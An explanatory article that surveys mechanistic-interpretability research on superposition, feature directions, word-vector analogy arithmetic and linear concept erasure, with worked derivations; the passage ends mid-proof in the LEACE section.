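# Superposition of features in embedding space, and whether sparsity makes their directions recoverable

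## What features, directions and sparsity mean

Superposition is when a neural network stores several properties of an input along overlapping directions of one vector, while keeping each property readable. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. A network turns every input, whether a word, a sentence or an image, into lists of numbers, and researchers want to know which combinations of those numbers correspond to which concepts. Many of them think that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. That space has far fewer independent directions than a language has concepts, and superposition would explain how the concepts fit. It relies on sparsity, which means that only a few of the possible concepts bear on any one input. Researchers still disagree about how far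 sparsity also allows an observer to recover the directions.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern form of the idea to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. It also links the idea closely to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with reconstructing a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements.

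### Representing a feature and reading it

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces d numbers, which form a vector h, the activation of the input at that layer. In a word-vector model, which assigns one fixed vector to each word, the activation is the word's vector, or embedding.

The basic tool for reading such a vector is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. For two vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The dot product of h with a vector of length one measures how far h extends in that vector's direction.

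A feature is a property of the input that takes a value, such as "is in French". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as any function from texts to numbers, so being about dogs is a feature of a text whether or not a network represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, are less comfortable with so wide a definition, because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. They consider counting only properties that humans understand, but object that a network might discover one that nobody understands yet. They tentatively prefer to count properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron. The wide definition is good enough for asking whether a network's activations reveal a property named in advance, but not for asking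 which directions are the network's own, because that question presupposes that "cat" has a better claim to being a feature than "cat plus car".

A feature has a direction if switching it on shifts the activation by the same vector, whatever else the input contains. If this holds for all n features, the activation is a sum:

h = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on the given input, and aᵢ is its representation vector, the direction that the feature adds to the activation when it is active. Representing features this way is called linear representation. The features themselves can still be very complicated. Elhage and colleagues point out that they are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from feature values to the activation is linear.

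The equation describes how values go into the activation. Getting them out is a separate matter, and Garg and colleagues give it a separate name. A feature is linearly accessible if some fixed probe vector bᵢ exists whose dot product with h comes within a permitted error ε of fᵢ, on every input under consideration. Putting the sum into the dot product shows what can go wrong:

bᵢ · h = fᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of fⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

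The first term is the signal, which equals fᵢ when bᵢ · aᵢ = 1. The rest is interference, the error that other active features cause when their representation vectors are not orthogonal to the probe vector of feature i.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not orthogonal. Suppose a_cat is (1, 0) and a_happy is (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Probing for "cat" with a_cat gives 1.6 instead of 1, because a_happy contributes 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because its dot product is 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy. Similarly, (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1 for "happy". A probe vector needs to be orthogonal to the *other* features' representation vectors, so it may have to point in a different direction from its own feature's representation vector.

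A feature's representation vector can point in a very different direction from the probe vector that reads it. Garg and colleagues start with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors. They add one large vector to every representation vector and a different large vector, nearly orthogonal to everything else, to every probe vector. The readings hardly change, but the representation vectors now all point in almost the same direction, and each is almost perpendicular to its own probe vector. This can't happen if both kinds of vector must have length close to one, but linear representation doesn't require that. So a researcher who finds a direction that predicts "cat" well has found a probe vector, but may not yet know the representation vector, which the network adds to the activation when a cat appears.

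### More directions than dimensions

The cat and happy probes cancel the interference completely because there are only two features in two dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, linear probes can't read every input exactly. The feature directions are then linearly dependent, so some combination of nonzero feature values adds up to the zero activation, and every probe returns 0 for it.

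Many more features can be read approximately, because a d-dimensional space has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions but vastly more nearly orthogonal ones. Garg and colleagues give the standard argument. It builds each vector from d entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, choosing each sign at random. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. The chance that it exceeds a tolerance μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs among n vectors, so the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is below n²e^(−dμ²/2). With 10,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the exponent is −50, and seven billion random directions would all stay within the tolerance with a probability of at least 99%. With 1,000 dimensions, the exponent is only −5 and the bound is too weak to be useful. The number of nearly orthogonal directions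 grows exponentially with d, but only once d is large compared with 1/μ².

Small overlaps also add up. If k features are active, each with a value of at most 1, and every overlap is below μ, the interference can come close to kμ. Sparsity, which means that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input, limits this interference by keeping k small. Theorists express sparsity either as a hard limit of k active features or as a small probability p that a given feature is active.

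Sparsity also determines which of several feature combinations a point represents. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with colours, giving red, green and blue one direction each in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three vectors sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't move the point. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) therefore lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two of the three colours may be active, salmon is excluded and every point in the plane represents exactly one colour.

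Even then, the dot product of the activation with a feature's vector doesn't always give that feature's value. With red and green both at 1, the dot product with red's vector is ½. Subtracting the smallest of the three dot products from each and multiplying the results by two thirds gives the right values. A readout is any map from an activation to feature values. This one is simple but not linear, because different colours have the smallest dot product at different points.

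Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" for a linear representation that holds more features than it has dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more exactly. It requires that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other, and that a single readout recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The second condition matters because a plane has room for a thousand directions, but they store nothing unless something can read them. By this definition the cat and happy features are already in superposition, even though there are enough dimensions for both, but the interesting case is when n is greater than d.

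Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron (one coordinate of the activation) to respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are very common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) recalls an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier language model. GPT-4's short explanations accounted for more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because, when there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to several features. Rotating the feature directions can also produce them, even without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that lie along the two axes of a plane, one neuron each. Turning both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron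 respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't overlap and rotating them back restores the original.

Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately gives a network some reason to line features up with neurons, but not a decisive one. In Chan's example, a layer multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. The neurons then respond to both x and y, even though the problem has two dimensions and only two features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The survey concludes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because we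 would expect to see them in several other cases too.

### Two features in one number

The smallest case of superposition fits on a few lines, and Shi and colleagues work it out in full. Two features f₁ and f₂ are each active (value 1) with probability p and inactive (value 0) otherwise, independently of each other. The activation is a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

The representation vectors are thus +1 and −1, which overlap as much as two directions can. The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a function common in neural networks that keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

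| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Estimates of f₁, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1−p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1−p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1−p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

The readout is wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel and the activation looks the same as for an empty input. The average squared error for each feature is therefore p².

Whether p² is small depends on how much there was to explain. The usual yardstick is R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the feature. A perfect readout scores 1, and a readout that ignores the activation and always returns the feature's average scores 0. The variance of each feature here is p(1−p), so

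R² = 1 − p²/(p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p)

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.99. As the features grow rarer, collisions become rare even relative to the features, so one number can represent two features almost perfectly.

A linear readout of h cannot recover f₁ accurately, however sparse the features are. The best linear estimate of f₁, allowing for an added constant, is h/2 + p, and its R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1−p), and the variance of h is twice that, so R² is exactly ½ for every p. Sparsity does not help because the estimate is wrong even when only one feature is active. When f₁ alone is active, the estimate is about half the correct value, and when f₂ alone is active, it is about −½ instead of 0. These errors occur as often as the features do, so as p falls, the mean squared error shrinks only in proportion to the variance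 of f₁.

The comparison depends heavily on how success is measured, though. To detect only whether f₁ is present, one can check whether h exceeds ½, which will be wrong no more often than the ReLU readout. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, adding a constant and a ReLU to a linear probe does not substantially reduce the number of dimensions needed to tell whether a feature is present on every input with at most k active features. Requiring success on *every* such input makes the number of dimensions grow roughly with k², whereas Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that growth in proportion to k is enough for a typical input with randomly chosen directions.

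Shi and colleagues compare sharing one number between the two features with storing f₁ exactly and always reporting f₂ as 0. Storing only f₁ gives a total squared error of p, against 2p² for sharing, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below ½. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because the readout could report the average of f₂ instead of 0. Sharing with this ReLU readout then has the lower error only when p is below ⅓. In both comparisons, its error is much lower for rare features. A poor linear probe score therefore does not show that a feature is absent from the activation.

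### What "recoverable" can mean

The two directions were given in the example, but the directions in a trained network are unknown, and the claim that features are "recoverable" can then mean quite different things. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a six-level scale, and three of the levels matter most for the directions.

Whether the feature values can be read when the directions are known depends on the geometry, the readout and the permitted error. The example shows the answer for one small case.

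Identification means finding the directions themselves from activations alone, up to their order, sign and scale. A good readout does not guarantee it. Suppose an observer sees only many samples of h from the example, which are mostly 0 and occasionally 1 or −1. Two rare features with opposite directions would produce these samples, but so would a single feature with three values, such as the sentiment of a sentence that is usually neutral. The observer cannot tell from the samples which explanation is correct. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few candidate directions at a time, are the best-known attempt to identify directions in practice.

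A probe shows what information can be read from an activation, but later layers may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that to show the network uses this information, researchers must intervene by changing the activation along the direction in question and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

Researchers disagree about all three, including how accurate the picture of a sparse sum of directions is. Elhage and colleagues believe that linear representation is widespread, and that networks place sparse features along nearly orthogonal directions and tolerate or filter the interference. A strong version of the linear view covers all concepts, while a weaker one, for which *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Sharkey and colleagues and Smith, covers only some. Engels and colleagues argue that certain features need more than one dimension. Csordás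 and colleagues argue that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, can store the sequence in a nonlinear form. Smith suggests that features may not always exist as stored objects, and may instead emerge from the workings of the network's circuits. Chan thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity, but wants to keep other explanations open. Prieto and colleagues accept superposition but dispute the usual view that interference is mere noise. Real features are correlated, so when "December" leaks into the reading of "Christmas", the leak often adds correct information.

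## The case from embedding arithmetic that concepts are directions

If a concept is a direction, switching it on should shift every activation by the same vector. Word vectors allow a simple check, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" differ in roughly one property. The step from "man" to "woman" should then also lead from "king" to "queen":

w_king − w_man + w_woman ≈ w_queen

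Here w_king is the vector of the word "king", and so on.

### The analogy test

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) turned this idea into a large test. They credited the king and queen example to an earlier paper. One of their models, skip-gram, learns word vectors by using each word to predict the words around it. It became the best-known form of word2vec, the family of models that most later theory applies to.

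A typical question is which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". The program computes w_biggest − w_big + w_small, ranks the vocabulary by cosine similarity to the result, and returns the highest-ranked word that isn't one of the three in the question. Only "smallest" counts as correct, so even a synonym is marked wrong.

The test has 8,869 semantic questions of five types, including capitals, currencies and male and female family words. It also has 10,675 syntactic questions of nine types, including comparatives, past tenses and plurals. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined them into questions. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions.

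The best vectors had 1,000 dimensions and came from a skip-gram model trained on six billion words of news. Their accuracy was 66.1% on the semantic questions, 65.1% on the syntactic ones, and 65.6% overall. Random guessing from a vocabulary of up to a million words would almost never succeed. Accuracy depended heavily on the training method, since with 640 dimensions and a smaller corpus, semantic accuracy was 9% for a recurrent network and 55% for skip-gram.

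The errors are often near misses. Adding the offset from copper to its symbol Cu correctly takes zinc to Zn and gold to Au, but it takes uranium to plutonium. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. We would expect this if each pair's offset combined a part shared across the relation with a part specific to that pair.

### Why the arithmetic can work

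Nobody trained these models on analogies, so the regularity must come from the text. The usual explanation starts from how often words appear near each other. Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window. Their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

It is 0 if the two words meet as often as chance would predict, and positive if they meet more often. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that, apart from adjustments for how training weights the pairs, word2vec's loss is lowest when the dot product of two word vectors equals the PMI of the words. (The model actually trains two vectors per word, which theorists often treat as one.)

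The next step is a premise about ratios, which Arora and colleagues (2016) and Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) used. For any third word x, it supposes that

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Suppose "beard" is eight times as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman". The premise is that it is also eight times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen". "Crown" is much more common near the royal words, but this doesn't matter as long as it is no more skewed towards "king" over "queen" than towards "man" over "woman".

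Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, and the overall probability of x cancels:

PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman)

Replacing each PMI by a dot product gives

w_x · (w_king − w_queen) = w_x · (w_man − w_woman)

This holds for every word x. If the word vectors span the whole space, two vectors that have the same dot product with all of them must be equal, so the constant ratio of probabilities makes the two offsets equal.

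In real text the premise holds only approximately. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) breaks down the resulting error by treating the analogy as a claim that "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "king" and "woman". The gap between w_king − w_man + w_woman and w_queen then comes partly from the inexact paraphrase and partly from statistical dependence between the words within each pair.

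The derivation still doesn't explain why the ratios should be constant. It also assumes that word vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every PMI exactly, but real ones have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words. Arora and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that words occupy a perfectly symmetric space of meanings. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that the directions of such a space would account for equal shares of the PMI table, whereas on Wikipedia the shares vary widely.

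Korchinski and colleagues derive the constant ratios from a model of words instead. Each word is a list of n attributes with values +1 or −1, such as male or female and royal or not. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) is then a product of n factors, one per attribute. In the simplest case, where both values of each attribute are equally common, the factor for attribute m is 1 + s_m if the two words agree on it and 1 − s_m if they disagree. The number s_m, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the attribute influences a word's company. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

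PMI(i, j) = c + the sum of γ_m α_m(i) α_m(j) over all attributes m

where α_m(i) is word i's value for attribute m, γ_m = ½ log[(1 + s_m)/(1 − s_m)], and c is a constant. Apart from c, this is the dot product of two vectors whose m-th coordinates are √γ_m times +1 or −1. Flipping one attribute moves a word's vector by 2√γ_m along one coordinate, whatever the word's other attributes are. This is linear representation as the previous section defined it, derived from an assumption about text. In their simulations, analogies become perfect once the vectors have as many dimensions as there are attributes.

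The logarithm is essential for analogies to hold. If vectors approximate the ratio itself, some of their dimensions eventually represent products of attributes, such as royal times female. The step from "man" to "woman" then differs from the step from "king" to "queen", and in the model, analogies get worse as dimensions are added. On Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithm also gave correct answers to more analogy questions than vectors built from the raw ratio.

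The model also explains an odd result of Chiang and colleagues (2020), who found that analogies survive even when the training text contains none of the word pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen". With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and 65,536 entries in its co-occurrence table. Only 256 of those entries belong to pairs that differ only in gender, too few to change the main directions much. The gender direction comes mostly from how often male and female words occur with the rest of the vocabulary. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the illustrating pairs from Wikipedia co-occurrence statistics, accuracy barely fell.

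The remaining gap is how word2vec compresses the table into a few hundred dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplify the training loss enough to solve it exactly. Their simplified model learns the leading eigenvectors (the directions that account for most of the table) of a matrix close to PMI:

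M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

PMI and M agree closely when words co-occur about as often as chance predicts. But PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never co-occur, while M stops at −2. Errors on rare pairs therefore dominate a least-squares compression of PMI. With 200 dimensions and two billion words of Wikipedia, word2vec correctly answered 68.0% of Mikolov's analogy questions and a compression of M answered 66.3%, but a compression of PMI answered only 8.4%. The algebra in the textbook derivation is correct, but the vectors that do well on analogies do not come from PMI itself.

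In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of theory to attributes with a continuous range, such as the time of year, and derive circles and curves rather than single directions. The case for directions is therefore strongest for attributes with a few separate values.

### What the analogy score overstates

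Linzen (2016), Rogers and colleagues (2017) and Nissim and colleagues (2020) objected to the analogy test because it excludes the question words from the possible answers and because nearest neighbours account for part of the score.

Because the test excludes the input words, it can count an answer as correct even when the two steps point in different directions. Suppose the step from "man" to "woman" is one unit east, while "queen" lies one unit east and two units north of "king". Taking the same step east from "king" leads to a point one unit from "king" and two units from "queen". The closest word is "king", but the test discards it and returns "queen" if no other word is nearer. This counts as correct, although the step from "king" to "queen" is 63 degrees away from the step from "man" to "woman". If "man" and "woman" had identical vectors, the arithmetic would return the nearest neighbour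 of "king", which might well be "queen". The test can get many plurals and verb forms right in the same way, since a word's closest neighbour is often another form of it.

Adding dimensions can inflate the score. Karkada and colleagues found that as the dimension grows, w_japan + w_paris − w_france can land further from w_tokyo and still count as correct, because the competing words have also moved further away. The number of questions also exaggerates the evidence, because the 2,500 questions about cities and states come from only 68 pairs, so one badly placed city affects dozens of them.

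*Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) avoids four-word questions, arguing that success depends largely on which words are in them. Instead, it averages the offsets of many pairs in a relation and tests whether the average carries each source word to its target. This is a fairer test of a direction because the quirks of any one pair have less influence.

Karkada and colleagues provide the best evidence that a relation's offsets share a direction despite these objections, because their test doesn't involve looking up a nearest word. They collected the offsets of about 30 pairs in each relation, such as "went" minus "going". The offsets would lie along one line if they were all equal, and would spread out like random noise if they were unrelated. They found one direction that stood out clearly from a background closely resembling noise. A few of the leading eigenvectors supplied most of that shared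 direction, and for verb tenses many of those eigenvectors related to history or change over time. Adding dimensions at first captured more of the shared direction and later added mostly noise. Relations with a stronger shared direction also scored better on analogies.

The 8.4% score for PMI is weaker support. The lenient rules applied to those vectors too, so the rules don't guarantee a high score. But the PMI vectors also did much worse on a standard test of word similarity (0.448, against 0.744 for word2vec), so their poor neighbours may explain part of the difference. I would not read the 68% as the share of analogies that form good parallelograms. For the relations tested, offsets do share a direction, but each pair's offset is a noisy copy of it.

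### From word vectors to language models

A language model's activation depends on the whole preceding text, so a word no longer has one fixed vector throughout the network. The model's last step still resembles word2vec, however. Every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next has an unembedding vector u, and the model gives it a probability proportional to e^(h · u), where h is the final activation. It follows that

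log P(queen) − log P(king) = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The offset between two words' unembedding vectors is a probe vector. Its dot product with the activation gives the log odds of one word against the other.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) built a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis on this fact. They define a concept through counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The concept has a direction in the unembedding space if the offsets of all its pairs are parallel. The hypothesis also concerns interventions. As described in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), moving the activation along a concept's vector should make that concept more probable without affecting unrelated ones.

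The model's behaviour does not determine the angles between concept directions, although researchers often claim that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every activation by 3 leaves all the dot products unchanged, and therefore all the model's probabilities. But the two vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8, so an ordinary cosine partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

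Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its gender, are orthogonal. In practice they use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. Stretching the coordinates also changes Σ, and the two changes cancel.

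The same matrix connects the two kinds of vector that the previous section distinguished. If an offset b is the probe vector for gender, Σ⁻¹b is the vector to add to the activation to change gender. If c is the probe vector for language, adding Σ⁻¹b changes the reading for language by cᵀΣ⁻¹b. This change is zero exactly when b and c are orthogonal under the causal inner product, so changing one of two orthogonal concepts has no side effect on the other.

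Finding near-orthogonal concepts is nevertheless weak evidence, because random concepts would also be nearly orthogonal. Whitening spreads the vocabulary evenly, and two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. A cosine near zero between language and gender therefore needs to be compared with the cosines between arbitrary pairs of concepts. Parallel offsets *within* a concept are much less likely to arise by chance, because offsets in random directions would have cosines near 0 with each other, and the hypothesis requires cosines well above that.

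### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. An animal can be a bird, a fish or a mammal, and "not a bird" is hardly a concept people write about. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2025) extended the hypothesis to such cases by giving each concept its own vector. The vectors for a set of alternatives are then the corners of a polytope, a figure with flat faces.

They also predict that the vector for a narrow concept, such as "bird", should equal the vector for a broader one, such as "animal", plus a refinement orthogonal to it. This is because turning a bird into a fish should change which animal the text is about, but not whether it is about an animal. They tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, by measuring the cosine between ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal and ℓ_animal, where ℓ stands for a concept's vector. For true pairs of a broader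 and a narrower concept, the cosines were close to zero.

The polytopes are weak evidence by themselves. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and in thousands of dimensions almost any few dozen points are the corners of some polytope. The right angle between the broader concept and the refinement seems to be stronger evidence, because unrelated vectors would not produce it. If ℓ_bird and ℓ_animal were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine in the test would be about −0.7 instead of 0.

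But the method of estimating the vectors can produce the right angle by itself. Suppose we estimate a concept's vector by averaging its words' vectors, and that all word vectors are random, orthogonal and of length one. Let "animal" cover N words, of which n are birds. The dot product of the two averages is then 1/N, because each of the n shared words contributes 1/(nN). The squared length of the "animal" average is also 1/N. The difference ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal is therefore exactly orthogonal to ℓ_animal, even though the word vectors contain no information about animals. Any random group of words and any subgroup of it would give the same result.

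Nava and Wyart compare true pairs with pairs in which they shuffled the broader concepts, and find cosines well away from zero for the shuffled pairs. This control doesn't remove the difficulty, because a shuffled broader concept usually no longer contains the narrower one's words. They estimate each vector from an independently chosen 70% of the words under the concept. If the word vectors were random and each estimate were a plain average of such a sample, a group of 10 words inside a group of 100 would give a cosine of about −0.1, against −0.3 for an unrelated group of 100. The right control is therefore a set of random groups nested in the same way as the real ones. This calculation doesn't refute the result of Park and colleagues, because their estimator is more elaborate than an average.

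Nava and Wyart's main argument uses a different test, which starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often. On average, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Suppose a small tree divides "organism" into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If co-occurrence depends only on distance, swapping the entire plant and animal branches leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. The directions that account for most of the table must be consistent with that symmetry. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading direction has the same sign for every word, and that among the directions that separate branches, those for broader splits have larger eigenvalues. With the curve they fitted to real text, the direction separating plants from animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7,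 while those separating flowers from trees and birds from fish have eigenvalues of 1.8.

They then looked for this order in real vectors. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting concept and measured how well the leading directions of the word vectors matched the predicted ones. The match was much better than for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Shuffling keeps the vectors and their number of dimensions and destroys only the connection with meaning, so high dimension alone can't explain the result. For Gemma, the result held with or without whitening.

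This supports the claim that the geometry of these vectors reflects hierarchies, but it weakens Park and colleagues' explanation. A model built only from co-occurrence also reproduces the near-right angles between broader concepts and refinements, though even without noise the angles are not exactly 90 degrees. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to the network without having arisen because it is useful. I think this mostly supports the view that concepts are directions, because common statistics of text can produce such directions without any special mechanism. It also means that finding them in the unembedding vectors does not prove that the network computes with them.

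### Shared directions, and how many there are

If the directions come from the data, different models trained on similar data should learn similar structures. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives one reason to expect this beyond word2vec. In its analysis, training a model to predict the next token makes concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics.

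*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of models. Earlier work had found that models with different architectures, and even models of images and of text, tend to agree on which items are similar. Bangachev and colleagues propose that the models share a sparse list of attributes for each item, which every model stores along its own set of directions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of various models, and the resulting sparse codes typically agreed better across models than the activations did.

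Their account also predicts that models should agree less on rare words, because they have less data from which to learn those words' attributes and so their vectors should be noisier. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models does fall as words become rarer, roughly as expected if the noise were proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. Subtracting each model's average activation and rescaling the result improved agreement, which suggests that some of the differences between models have little to do with attributes.

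I find this result encouraging but indirect. An autoencoder that must describe each activation with few latents may discard the details on which models differ. The codes would then agree better across models whether or not the autoencoder's directions were the ones the network uses. The result fits a shared linear structure well, but other kinds of shared structure could also survive this loss of detail.

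*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) connects such structure to what a network can do. In a controlled experiment, it trains transformers on an artificial task with entities in several categories. The models first learn the facts, then learn to combine them, and complete analogies between categories only after the embeddings of corresponding entities have become geometrically aligned. Training does not always produce this alignment. The ability to complete analogies depends heavily on the data and the training settings, and larger models do not always do better. The study also reports signs of the same mechanism in pretrained language models.

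At its strongest, the case is that text gives many contrasts a roughly constant offset, that word vectors and language models both inherit it, and that different models probably inherit much the same structure. This doesn't show that the space holds more features than it has dimensions. Mikolov's test covers 14 types of relation, and the best vectors have 1,000 dimensions, so the 14 offsets could all be at right angles to each other. In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, every attribute has its own dimension, so there is no superposition, yet the analogies are perfect.

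A consistent offset is good evidence that a contrast has a direction, but it doesn't show how many features there are or how much their directions overlap. Suppose the vector for "king" is a_royal + a_male and the vector for "queen" is a_royal + a_female. Subtracting them leaves a_male − a_female. This offset doesn't determine either gender vector separately, and it would be the same if gender were a single feature with a positive and a negative value. Any component the two gender vectors share also cancels, including the large common vector that Garg and colleagues add to every representation vector in their construction.

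## The case from erasing a concept with a linear map

Analogies show that a contrast shifts the activation in a roughly constant direction. Erasure experiments test the same idea by deleting a direction and checking what information disappears. Suppose a classifier can tell from a network's activations whether a text is about a man or a woman, but after a researcher deletes one direction out of several hundred, no classifier can. If the rest of the activation is unchanged, the information about gender must have been in the deleted direction.

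Erasing a concept with a linear map supports the view that concepts are directions if no classifier of any kind can recover the concept afterward. The usual methods guarantee only that no *linear* classifier can, and a linear map can achieve this for any concept, however the network stores it. Erasure therefore supports the view only in combination with other evidence.

### From one gender direction to many

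Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) wanted to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. They took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" and used the main directions of those differences as a gender subspace. They then set the components of neutral words in this subspace to zero and made these words equally distant from male and female words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that this mostly hid the bias, because words with the same original bias still clustered together.

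In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded by learning the directions from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the component of every activation along the classifier's probe vector. It repeats these two steps on what is left until no linear classifier predicts the concept better than guessing.

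Before INLP, a linear classifier perfectly separated the 7,500 most male-biased words from the 7,500 most female-biased words in a vocabulary of 150,000. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%. Removing directions chosen by hand worked much less well. With ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man" removed, a linear classifier still reached 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. INLP also eliminated the gender clusters, although a profession's original bias still correlated strongly with the original bias of its nearest neighbours (0.734, down from 0.852).

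Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the words by their position along the difference between "he" and "she", so a linear classifier was bound to separate them. The perfect score at the start is therefore not evidence that gender is a direction. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), found that a single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers. It removes the difference between the average male and the average female vector, and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less than INLP did. To explain why removing one direction can work about as well as removing dozens, we need to know exactly when linear classifiers fail.

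### When linear classifiers fail

Belrose and colleagues answer this in *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Let z be a label that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations of the two classes. The following three statements are equivalent:

- No linear classifier achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
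- The class means m₁ and m₀ are equal.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with z.

A loss is convex if the average loss over several scores is never below the loss at the average score. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

If the class means are equal, a linear classifier's average score is the same in both classes. Replacing every score with that average can't increase the average of a convex loss, and it makes the classifier a constant guess. So no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

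For the other direction, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which is to predict z = 1 with probability p every time. The gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights at this point is

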